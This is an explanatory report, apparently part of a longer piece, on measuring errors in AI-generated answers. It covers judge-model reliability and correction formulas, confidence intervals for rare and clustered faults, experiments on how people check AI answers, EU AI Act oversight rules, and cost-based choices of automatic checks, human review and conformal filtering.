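The researchers compared two ways of scoring these answers. In the first, a model compared the whole answer with the correct one and rated it from 1 to 5. In the second, a program called RAGAS compared the two answers claim by claim and calculated an F₁ score. A cheaper variant used an open model to split the answers into claims and a small separate model to compare the claims. A Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that each additional error lowered the score by the same amount, and a Kendall correlation of −1 would mean that versions with more errors always scored lower.

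| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | Six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim by claim, RAGAS | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim by claim, variant | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim by claim, variant | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Claim-by-claim checking tracked the true error level better, probably because its score changes whenever another claim fails. The average RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which matches the one-fifth of facts still correct in the last version. An overall rating has only five values. Under the study's instructions, an answer with "multiple factual inaccuracies" gets a 2, so answers with three and five errors may well get the same rating.

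Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the six models that gave overall ratings, and its correlations were weaker in that role (−0.74 and −0.86). This suggests the method matters more than the model, though the comparison is imperfect because in the claim-by-claim variant Llama only split the answers and another model did the checking.

The test also favours methods that count errors, because it defines the error level by the number of altered facts. The second version contains only one error, but it is useless to someone who asks when the Declaration was adopted. A judge that gives this version a 2 may be right about how serious the error is, but the test would count that score against the judge. The results therefore support using claim-by-claim checking to measure how much of an answer is wrong, but not how much harm the errors would do. The experiments also date from 2025 and used models that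 are now old.

### Whether a judge that works on one dataset works on another

Ding and colleagues tested eight automatic scorers on sentences that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by their cited evidence. The table shows how often each scorer ranks a random supported sentence above a random unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The first scorer, an entailment model, was trained to predict whether one text follows from another. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and MiniCheck was built to check claims against documents.

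| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA (questions from experts) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but nearly useless on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. It also did best on HAGRID, so long answers alone don't explain its failure on LFQA. The long evidence passages in LFQA may be the reason, but the study could not establish this. On ExpertQA, no scorer did much better than chance.

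Past results were also a poor guide to choosing a scorer. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and applied it to a fourth, it scored on average 0.17 lower than the best scorer for that dataset. Always using MiniCheck would have reduced that gap to 0.04. They recommend labelling a sample of the material to be scored and testing the candidate scorers on it. Their results concern single sentences, and they did not test whether the choice of scorer changes which AI system ranks first.

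A general-purpose judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, was steadier, with scores of 0.73 to 0.92 on four datasets. But it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15 percent of the items.

Agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that either is right. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled the same 160 sentences and had a kappa of 0.83 with each other, but only about 0.47 with the human labels. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. Gharsallah and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark in which the human labels were faulty for 35 of the 80 examples that the three best automatic methods appeared to get wrong.

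A judge can also be much less accurate in some languages than in others. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a large open model, Qwen3-235B, decide whether news summaries were faithful to their articles. When asked a single overall question, the model was 78 percent accurate in Spanish but 55 percent accurate in Amharic, where guessing would give 50. Scoring separate criteria and combining the scores with a small model trained on English labels raised accuracy in 11 of 12 tests across two datasets. The exception was Burmese. Accuracy in Amharic still reached only 65 percent.

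Using a larger judge does not reliably solve these problems. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the right evidence, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the correct verdict on 186 of 300 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156. The larger model declined to decide more often, and was no more accurate when it did decide.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

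If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct its results. Suppose a judge flags 20 percent of claims as faulty. Tests on human-labelled claims show that it catches 90 percent of faulty claims and passes 92 percent of sound ones, so it wrongly flags 8 percent of sound claims. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

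$$\text{true fault rate} = \frac{\text{flagged} - \text{false alarms}}{\text{caught} - \text{false alarms}} = \frac{0.20 - 0.08}{0.90 - 0.08} \approx 14.6\%$$

Among 1,000 claims, about 146 are faulty, and the judge flags 132 of them. It also flags 68 of the 854 sound claims, so about a third of its 200 flags are false alarms.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that uncorrected scores make weak systems look better than they are and strong systems look worse. With this judge, a system with faults in 10 percent of its claims would appear to have faults in 16.2 percent, and a system with faults in 2 percent would appear to have them in 9.6 percent. The first system's true fault rate is five times the second's, but its uncorrected rate is less than twice as high.

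The correction adds uncertainty because the judge's error rates are estimates. If 1,000 claims are scored and the error rates come from 100 faulty and 100 sound claims that people labelled, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 20 percent. An interval based only on the 1,000 raw verdicts is narrower, from 17.5 to 22.5 percent, but it doesn't include the best estimate of 14.6 percent.

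Running the judge on more claims barely reduces the margin of error. Scoring 10,000 claims instead of 1,000 would reduce it from about 6.7 points either way to 6.1, while having people label another 100 sound claims would reduce it to about 5.2. For the same reason, the large number of citations in Seo and colleagues' study makes sampling error negligible but does not correct their judge's errors.

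In practice, researchers have to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new material as on the labelled material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 87.1 percent of the similar pairs and 96.8 percent of the dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs. But none of the labelled pairs came from two human-written reviews, and the paper states that the rates were not tested on such pairs.

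Correcting for a judge's errors can even rank two systems wrongly if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose systems A and B both have faults in 10 percent of their claims, but B's faults are subtler and the judge catches only 60 percent of them. The judge flags 13.2 percent of B's claims. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on A gives B a fault rate of 6.3 percent, so B seems much better than A.

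*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and two judge models graded them. Both judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. People who compare systems should therefore label a sample of answers from each one.

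### Rare faults

Fabrications can be so rare that a test finds none. If 1 percent of claims contain a fabrication, a sample of 300 independent claims will contain none about 5 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Finding no fabrication in 300 claims is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1 percent.

For other sample sizes, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of claims. Xu and colleagues could not trace about three in every 10,000 references in published papers. To show that an assistant does no worse than that, a tester would need to check about 10,000 claims and find no fabrications.

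The usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when the count is zero, which is wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for any test with fewer than a few hundred data points.

These limits also assume that the checker notices every fabrication. If it catches only 60 percent of them, finding none in 300 claims is compatible with a true rate of 1.7 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, reports a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

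False alarms can also outnumber real fabrications, as they did in Xu and colleagues' check of published papers. The judge in the earlier example would wrongly flag about 24 of 300 sound claims. For rare faults, it makes more sense to have people check every flag and a random sample of the claims the judge passed.

### Claims from the same answer

Because errors tend to cluster within answers, 20 claims from one answer provide less information than 20 claims from 20 answers. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models:

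$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(\bar{n} - 1)$$

Here *n̄* is the average number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If the 1,000 claims in the earlier example come from 50 answers of 20 claims each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 1,000 claims then carry as much information as about 345 independent claims, and the interval for the true fault rate widens from 7–20 percent to about 6–22 percent.

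Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, but they don't need it if they resample whole answers. A program draws 50 answers at random from the 50 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the claims in each answer it draws and recalculates the fault rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this automatically. The study of scientific reviews resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times and also varied the judge's error rates in each round, so that the interval included both kinds of uncertainty.

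Resampling needs a reasonable number of answers. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for a related method. Resampling also fails when the sample contains no faults, because every round gives zero. If the 300 claims without a fabrication came from 15 answers, it is safer to count answers. None of the 15 contained a fabrication, which is compatible with up to 18 percent of all answers containing one.

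Answers to the same question are also related, which matters for audits such as the EBU and BBC's, which had only 30 questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a test's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the test represents. To calculate a confidence interval for accuracy on the wider range, a program should resample questions instead of answers.

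### What to report with each figure

Few published scores come with all the information needed to interpret them. In a draft guide opened for comment in 2026, NIST asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and not to generalise beyond what a test covers, according to ExecutiveGov. But an interval is of little use if readers don't know what was counted or how often the judge was wrong. The table shows the minimum information to report for the example above, assuming the faults are claims that their citations do not support.

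| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | A claim fails if the cited passage does not bear it out, whether or not the claim is true |
| Unit | Single claims, not whole answers |
| Denominator | All 1,000 claims, including those without a citation |
| Sample | 50 answers, one for each of 50 questions drawn at random from a month of users' questions about official reports |
| Judge error | The judge catches 90% of unsupported claims and passes 92% of supported ones, measured on 100 of each that people had labelled |
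| Result and interval | 14.6% unsupported after correction (20% before), with a 95% interval of about 6% to 22% that allows for claims from the same answer |
| Model version and date | The exact versions of the assistant and the judge, whether web search was on, and the dates of the test |

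## Experiments with people who check AI answers

The number of errors a person catches in an AI-generated answer depends partly on what else is on the screen. Researchers have compared several aids for checkers, including the source document, extracts from it, model-written explanations, and confidence labels. The main danger is over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

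### Articles, extracts and explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 162 participants were members of the American public recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering where the study took place, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect according to the article, so the task tested evidential support.

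The model, GPT-OSS-20B, got all 15 answers right, so the researchers also instructed it to write plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta for a study that took place in Scotland. On average, 30 percent of the answers participants saw were wrong.

The experiment had three groups of 54 people. The first could open and search the whole article as a PDF. The second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B. The figures that begin with "about" are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

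| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the kind of mistake people made depended heavily on what they were given. If 30 of 100 answers were wrong, a person with the whole article would accept about eight wrong answers and reject about six right ones. A person with explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right one.

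Explanations save time because the reader doesn't have to find the relevant sentence or compare it with the answer, but that comparison is how a reader would notice an error. Irons and colleagues connect their result to older research on automation, which found that people usually do better when a machine gathers information for them, but become worse at detecting errors when it also recommends a decision.

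The wording of the prompt probably made the problem worse. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they prompted the model to justify the answer, even when it was wrong. The model sometimes objected anyway, but many participants must have mistaken a one-sided defence for an independent check. A model instructed to look for errors might have been more useful.

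Participants in all three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, so those who missed the most errors seem to have been unaware of it. They did not trust the explanations any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they rated their trust in the AI that had written the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups.

The three paragraphs cut the time by 28 percent, with no sign that people caught fewer errors. But the paragraphs also led people to reject more right answers, possibly because the extracts left out something people needed.

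### Evidence with and without a verdict

An experiment at Google DeepMind also found that people did best with evidence alone, this time when judging factual correctness. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked paid raters whether sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate. All the raters could search the web, and some also had help from an AI assistant that searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

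The main comparison covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. The assistant's verdicts on these were right only 60.5 percent of the time. Raters were split into ten conditions of about 72 people each, and each condition showed them different parts of the assistant's output. The table shows how often raters were right in four of the conditions.

| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
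|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| The same, with a confidence score as well | 84% | Significantly worse than no help |

Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised people's accuracy over all 280 sentences, to 73.3 percent. They helped when the assistant's verdict was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but led people to over-rely on the assistant when it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did not cause significant over-reliance, but showing it with a confidence score did.

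Quotations can be useful even when the assistant's verdict is wrong, because the assistant may have found good evidence and misread it. A rater who sees only the quotations can still reach the right conclusion.

Search results without selected quotations made little difference, and neither did a "debate" in which the assistant argued both for and against the sentence's accuracy. The debate was twice as long as any other form of help, so raters may have ignored much of it.

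Evidence also stopped helping as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Search results and quotations no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate than they were without help. An organisation that tests an aid on new staff may therefore overestimate how much it helps experienced staff.

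People also seem to use evidence less when the AI explains its answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, along with two documents they could open. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, but relied on them less when the system also explained its verdict. In an earlier pilot study, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI. For the main study, the researchers added a five-minute limit and asked participants whether they would use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. People who have more time and are asked to judge the claim itself may therefore rely on the AI less than these participants did.

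### Confidence labels

A label takes less time to read than a quotation, and some users want to know how reliable their assistant is. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Another felt that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

Labels that show a model's uncertainty can lead people to check its answers less without making those people more accurate. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no information about the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the words the model was least certain about. Everyone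 could open the links in the answer or search the web.

The diagram reduced the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 56 to 32 percent, and the share on which they searched from 34 to 25 percent. Shading individual words did not significantly change how much people checked, but it raised their agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. The score for the whole answer did not significantly change checking or agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. All four groups got between 62 and 66 percent of the questions right, with no significant difference between them. Although the group with the diagram checked less, it was not significantly faster.

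These results may apply more to poor labels than to labels in general. The model generated its own uncertainty scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select accurate ones because they wanted to reproduce current practice. Models are often overconfident when wrong, so such scores are a poor guide to the errors.

A much larger experiment measured what people thought of an answer, but not whether they checked it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most screenshots indicated high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

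People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 on a scale of 1 to 5, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. They also rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The arbitrary label affected their judgment as much as whether the answer was correct. Both differences were small, even though one of the incorrect answers gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams instead of 100. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of label they had seen no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

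Asking people how often they check AI answers is a poor substitute for observing them. In a survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time. But in an earlier experiment cited in *Show me the evidence*, participants opened at least one of the sources supplied with an answer only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

### One label or several

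No published experiment seems to have tested whether people check AI answers better with separate labels for correctness, figures, fabrication and support than with a single label. None seems to have recorded how much people check after they learn an assistant's measured error rate.

The best argument for separate labels is that people interpret a single label differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Separate labels could at least distinguish a claim that is probably true from one that the source supports.

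But separate labels give people more to read, and the medical experiment shows that more detail about uncertainty can discourage them from looking at the sources. The labels would also need clear names.

A prototype by Farzi and colleagues helps lawyers check AI summaries of depositions, which are transcripts of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A model first lists the facts in the transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The system then highlights facts that are missing from the summary and labels each citation separately for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In one example, the summary mentions a life insurance policy worth 10 million dollars, but the cited testimony supports the amount without specifying life insurance. The system labels this citation "accurate" and "covered" but "insufficient". A lawyer in a hurry could easily take "accurate" to mean that the sentence is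 right.

The paper demonstrates the prototype on nine depositions but reports no experiment with people, so it provides no evidence that the labels help them find errors. A model assigns the labels, and a wrong label could mislead a lawyer as a wrong explanation misled CSIRO's participants.

A useful experiment would give two groups the same answers, with a single label for one group and separate labels for the other, and count the errors each group caught. It should also limit how much people can check, since few have time to check everything. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of ways to display uncertainty in long answers, limits checking by giving participants five "verification credits" to spend on each answer.

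### Which errors people catch

The choice of aid mattered most for long answers. Irons and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy between the aids on short answers, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with three paragraphs were also less accurate than those with the whole article, but that difference could be due to chance.

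One of the wrong lists was partly true. The article recommended extra feeding for predators to stop them from eating the eggs of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The wrong answer also recommended feeding stations, but added limits on hunting permits and a public education campaign. A reader who finds support for the first item may accept the whole list. Splitting such answers into separate claims before people check them might help, but the experiment did not test this.

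None of these experiments reports separately how often people catch wrong figures, fabrications and unsupported claims, but we can infer which aids could reveal which errors. An extract can show that the port agency employed 527 people, not 572, if the search finds the right paragraph. A checker usually needs the whole document or a complete list of its facts to find an important omission. To recognize that a page is outdated, the checker has to look at other sources, as DeepMind's raters could.

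### How far the results apply to ordinary work

Most of the participants were paid members of the public with no stake in the answers. CSIRO's task took 17 minutes on average and the medical task took 24. A lawyer who is liable for a filing has more reason to be careful, and a specialist may notice errors that a novice would miss. But professionals also check answers when they are tired or short of time, conditions that a 17-minute session does not reproduce.

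The error rates were also high, at 30 percent in CSIRO's experiment and 50 percent in the medical one. At a lower rate, the same behaviour would produce very different totals. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and CSIRO's participants judged them as before, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Aid | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Judgments that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
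| Whole article | 13 | 87 | 90% |
| Three paragraphs | 10 | 151 | 84% |
| Explanation | 30 | 18 | 95% |

Explanations would then produce the highest overall accuracy, even though people using them would miss 60 percent of the errors. With the three paragraphs, people would reject almost four right answers for every wrong one they caught. An organisation that evaluates its checkers by overall accuracy could therefore choose the aid with which people miss the most errors.

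People would probably behave differently in practice. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people work with an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of the diagrams it generated. People who saw more errors used the AI less. If checkers adjust in the same way, those who rarely see an error will accept more answers without a close look, and they will catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in these experiments.

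## Using the separate measures to decide how much checking is needed

An organisation that relies on an AI system has to decide which answers to check, and how thoroughly. Checking is proportionate when its kind and amount match the likelihood of the errors it should catch and the harm they would cause. Separate measures show how likely each kind of error is, but the organisation has to estimate the harm itself.

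### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy and human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 15* requires developers to give these systems an appropriate level of accuracy, and to state that level and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also cover human oversight measures and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

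*Article 14* requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Developers must enable the people overseeing the system to override its output and to remain aware of automation bias (over-reliance).

The Act's list of high-risk uses (*Annex III*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes systems that help courts research facts and law, and systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits or calculate credit scores. General question answering is not on the list. These rules would therefore cover a court's research assistant, but normally not a tool that summarises a port agency's annual report.

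The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them shortly beforehand, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU rules.

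None of these articles requires separate measures. Article 15 does not name any metric, and aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think-tank report, explains that this is because high-risk systems and their uses vary so much that it is hard to find criteria that are both general and useful. A developer could apparently comply with Article 15 by declaring a single percentage of correct answers. But the organisation using the system would then find it hard to comply with Article 14, because it couldn't tell from that percentage whether to guard against wrong figures or invented references.

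*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for government analysts, is closer to this section's reasoning. It defines risk as the likelihood of an error combined with its effect. Analysts can rarely change the effect, so extra checks mainly reduce the likelihood. When time is short, they should deal with the greatest risks first and tell whoever commissioned the work which risks remain. An analysis needs more checking if a decision depends on it alone than if it is one piece of evidence among many. The same approach applies to AI models, although their internal workings are hard to inspect, but the chapter on proportionality doesn't prescribe any accuracy measures for them.

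American guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, from August 2026, sets out a draft method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. They choose the concepts they want to measure, then the tests that will produce data on each. They could choose correctness, numerical accuracy, fabrication and support, but the framework doesn't prescribe these.

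### Which check suits which fault

The cheapest effective check depends on what is wrong with the answer:

| Fault | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference or quotation | A program looks up the title, or searches the source documents for the quoted words | A real reference cited for the wrong claim |
| Wrong figure | A program compares the figure with the original data and repeats any calculation | A correct figure from the wrong series |
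| Unsupported claim | A person reads the cited passage | A false claim that the source also makes |
| Other factual error | A specialist judges the claim, or looks for independent sources | Errors outside the specialist's knowledge |

The first two checks take little effort because they are mostly automated. They should come before the others, so that nobody reads a passage or consults a specialist about a reference that does not exist.

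Programs can also check whether a number has the right role and fits with the other figures in a document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), by Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI, describes a program that looks for each figure in the source text, first as an exact match and then as a close one. The program also looks for the figure near a label such as "Amount Due:", so a number that is in the document but has a different role gets a lower score. Finally, it tests whether the figures are consistent, for example whether the items on an invoice add up to the total and whether the invoice date comes before the due date.

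None of these checks finds omissions, which still require a person with the whole document.

### A worked example

Suppose a ministry uses an assistant to answer questions about official reports. A test has measured how often each fault occurs, and the ministry has estimated the cost in euros of each fault that goes unnoticed. The figures are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, no answer has more than one fault. An "unsupported claim" here means a true claim whose cited source does not support it.

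| Fault | Share of answers | Cost if missed | Expected loss per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 6% | 50 | 3.00 |
| Fabrication | 1% | 200 | 2.00 |
| Unsupported claim | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Other factual error | 4% | 40 | 1.60 |
| **All faults** | **26%** | | **7.35** |

The most common fault causes the smallest loss, and fabrications cause more than a quarter of the total although they affect only one answer in a hundred. A check is worth its cost if

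$$\text{fault rate} \times \text{share caught} \times \text{cost if missed} > \text{cost of the check}$$

Looking up the references costs 0.05 euros per answer and catches 95 percent of fabrications. It saves 1.90 euros per answer (0.01 × 0.95 × 200), or 38 times its cost. Recomputing the figures costs 0.50 euros per answer and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, which saves 2.40 euros (0.06 × 0.80 × 50).

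Reading every cited source costs 4 euros per answer, because a person has to do it. The reader catches 70 percent of unsupported claims and half of the other factual errors. The saving is

$$0.15 \times 0.70 \times 5 + 0.04 \times 0.50 \times 40 = 0.525 + 0.80 \approx 1.3$$

which is only a third of the cost. A reader might also notice some of the fabrications and wrong figures that the programs had missed, but those account for only 0.70 euros of loss, so even catching all of them would not make up the difference.

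The next table adds the checks one at a time. The last column shows the total if every missed fault cost ten times as much.

| Checks | Cost of checking | Loss from missed faults | Total | Total with tenfold stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 73.50 |
| References | 0.05 | 5.45 | 5.50 | 54.55 |
| References and figures | 0.55 | 3.05 | 3.60 | 31.05 |
| References, figures and every source | 4.55 | 1.73 | 6.28 | 21.80 |

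At the original stakes, the ministry does best with only the two automatic checks. Adding the third check, reading every source, loses 2.7 euros per answer. Doing all three is still cheaper than doing none, so a manager who compared only those two options would pay for the reading without noticing the loss. At ten times the stakes, reading every source saves about 13 euros per answer at the same cost of 4 euros, so it is clearly worthwhile. It breaks even at about three times the original stakes.

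Reading a random sample is a better use of money than reading everything, because without a sample the ministry would not find out if unsupported claims became more common or if the assistant started to make a new kind of error. If people read 5 percent of answers, the ministry spends 0.20 euros per answer and prevents only 0.07 euros of loss, so the other 0.13 euros pays for this information.

The overall fault rate of 26 percent would not have been enough to work any of this out. Suppose a second assistant also has faults in 26 percent of its answers, with unsupported claims in 24 percent, other factual errors in 1.5 percent, wrong figures in 0.5 percent and no fabrications. Its expected loss is 2.05 euros per answer, and none of the three checks is worth its cost. Looking up references would catch nothing, recomputing would save 0.20 euros but cost 0.50, and reading would save 1.14 euros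 but cost 4.

Adding an average cost per fault doesn't solve the problem. For the first assistant, that average would be about 28 euros, and multiplying it by 26 percent gives the right total loss. But each check catches only certain faults, so the average doesn't show how much of that loss a particular check would prevent.

### Sending doubtful answers to people

Most of the money spent on reading goes on answers with nothing wrong. Routing reduces this waste by using software to flag doubtful answers. People read those and a small random sample of the others, and the rest go out unread. In the ministry's case, reading an answer is worth 4 euros only if its risk is about three times the average, so the flags have to be fairly good at finding those answers.

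Flags also have to target the right fault. Suppose a judge model flags 90 percent of the answers with an unsupported claim and 8 percent of all others. People then read about 20 percent of answers, which costs 0.81 euros per answer overall and saves only 0.54. Suppose a different flag targets the other factual errors, perhaps by picking out answers on subjects whose rules changed recently. It catches only 60 percent of those errors and also flags 8 percent of the remaining answers. People then read about 10 percent of answers, which costs 0.40 euros per answer overall and saves 0.52. The second flag is the better investment, even though it catches a smaller share of its target errors, because each of those errors costs eight times as much as an unsupported claim.

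A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding which answers need checking, as the test on legal citations showed. The FlowX.AI system instead relies on its comparison with the source text. If it can't find the key figures from a document there, it declines to answer or sends the document to a person. Răduță and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary insurer whose assistant misreads the amounts on claims. The figures in the example are invented, so they are not evidence of how many errors the system would catch in practice.

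Răduță and colleagues argue for several layers of checks because a judge that catches 95 percent of unsupported answers still lets 5 percent through. A second check that catches 80 percent of unsupported answers cuts this to 1 percent if the two checks fail independently, but the figure stays at 5 percent if the second catches nothing the first missed. Two language model judges may well fail together, because both can accept the same plausible but false statement. Comparing figures with the source text does not depend on plausibility, so it is a better second check than another judge.

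Human reviewers are not an independent check either if they simply follow the AI. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for evaluating documents such as grant proposals that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they can see the AI's. It then shows the two side by side, with excerpts from the document behind each of the AI's conclusions. This should reduce over-reliance on the AI, but it also removes most of the time saved, so it suits a few high-stakes decisions better than many routine answers. The paper demonstrates the tool on one research article and doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more errors with it.

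### Deleting doubtful claims

Instead of sending doubtful claims to a person, a program can delete them. Conformal filtering does this with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The developer collects answers to *n* calibration questions, splits them into claims and has each claim labelled true or false.
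2. A scoring program gives every claim a score for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true.
4. The developer sorts these *n* thresholds and picks one high enough to cover the desired share of answers.
5. When the system answers a new question, the program deletes every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

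If α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim, the chosen threshold τ is number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every claim scoring above } \tau \text{ is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and α at 10 percent, τ is the 90th-lowest of their thresholds. A new question also has a threshold, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than τ, in which case the filter leaves only true claims.

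The guarantee holds even when the scoring program is poor, but the threshold then has to be so high that few claims remain. In the extreme case, the program deletes every claim, and the empty answer satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in practice. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, they tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and questions from web searches, giving the models a reference text for each question. When they required a high level of factuality, the filters kept only a small share of the true claims and often left nothing. The researchers recommend that developers also report how many answers are not empty and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question.

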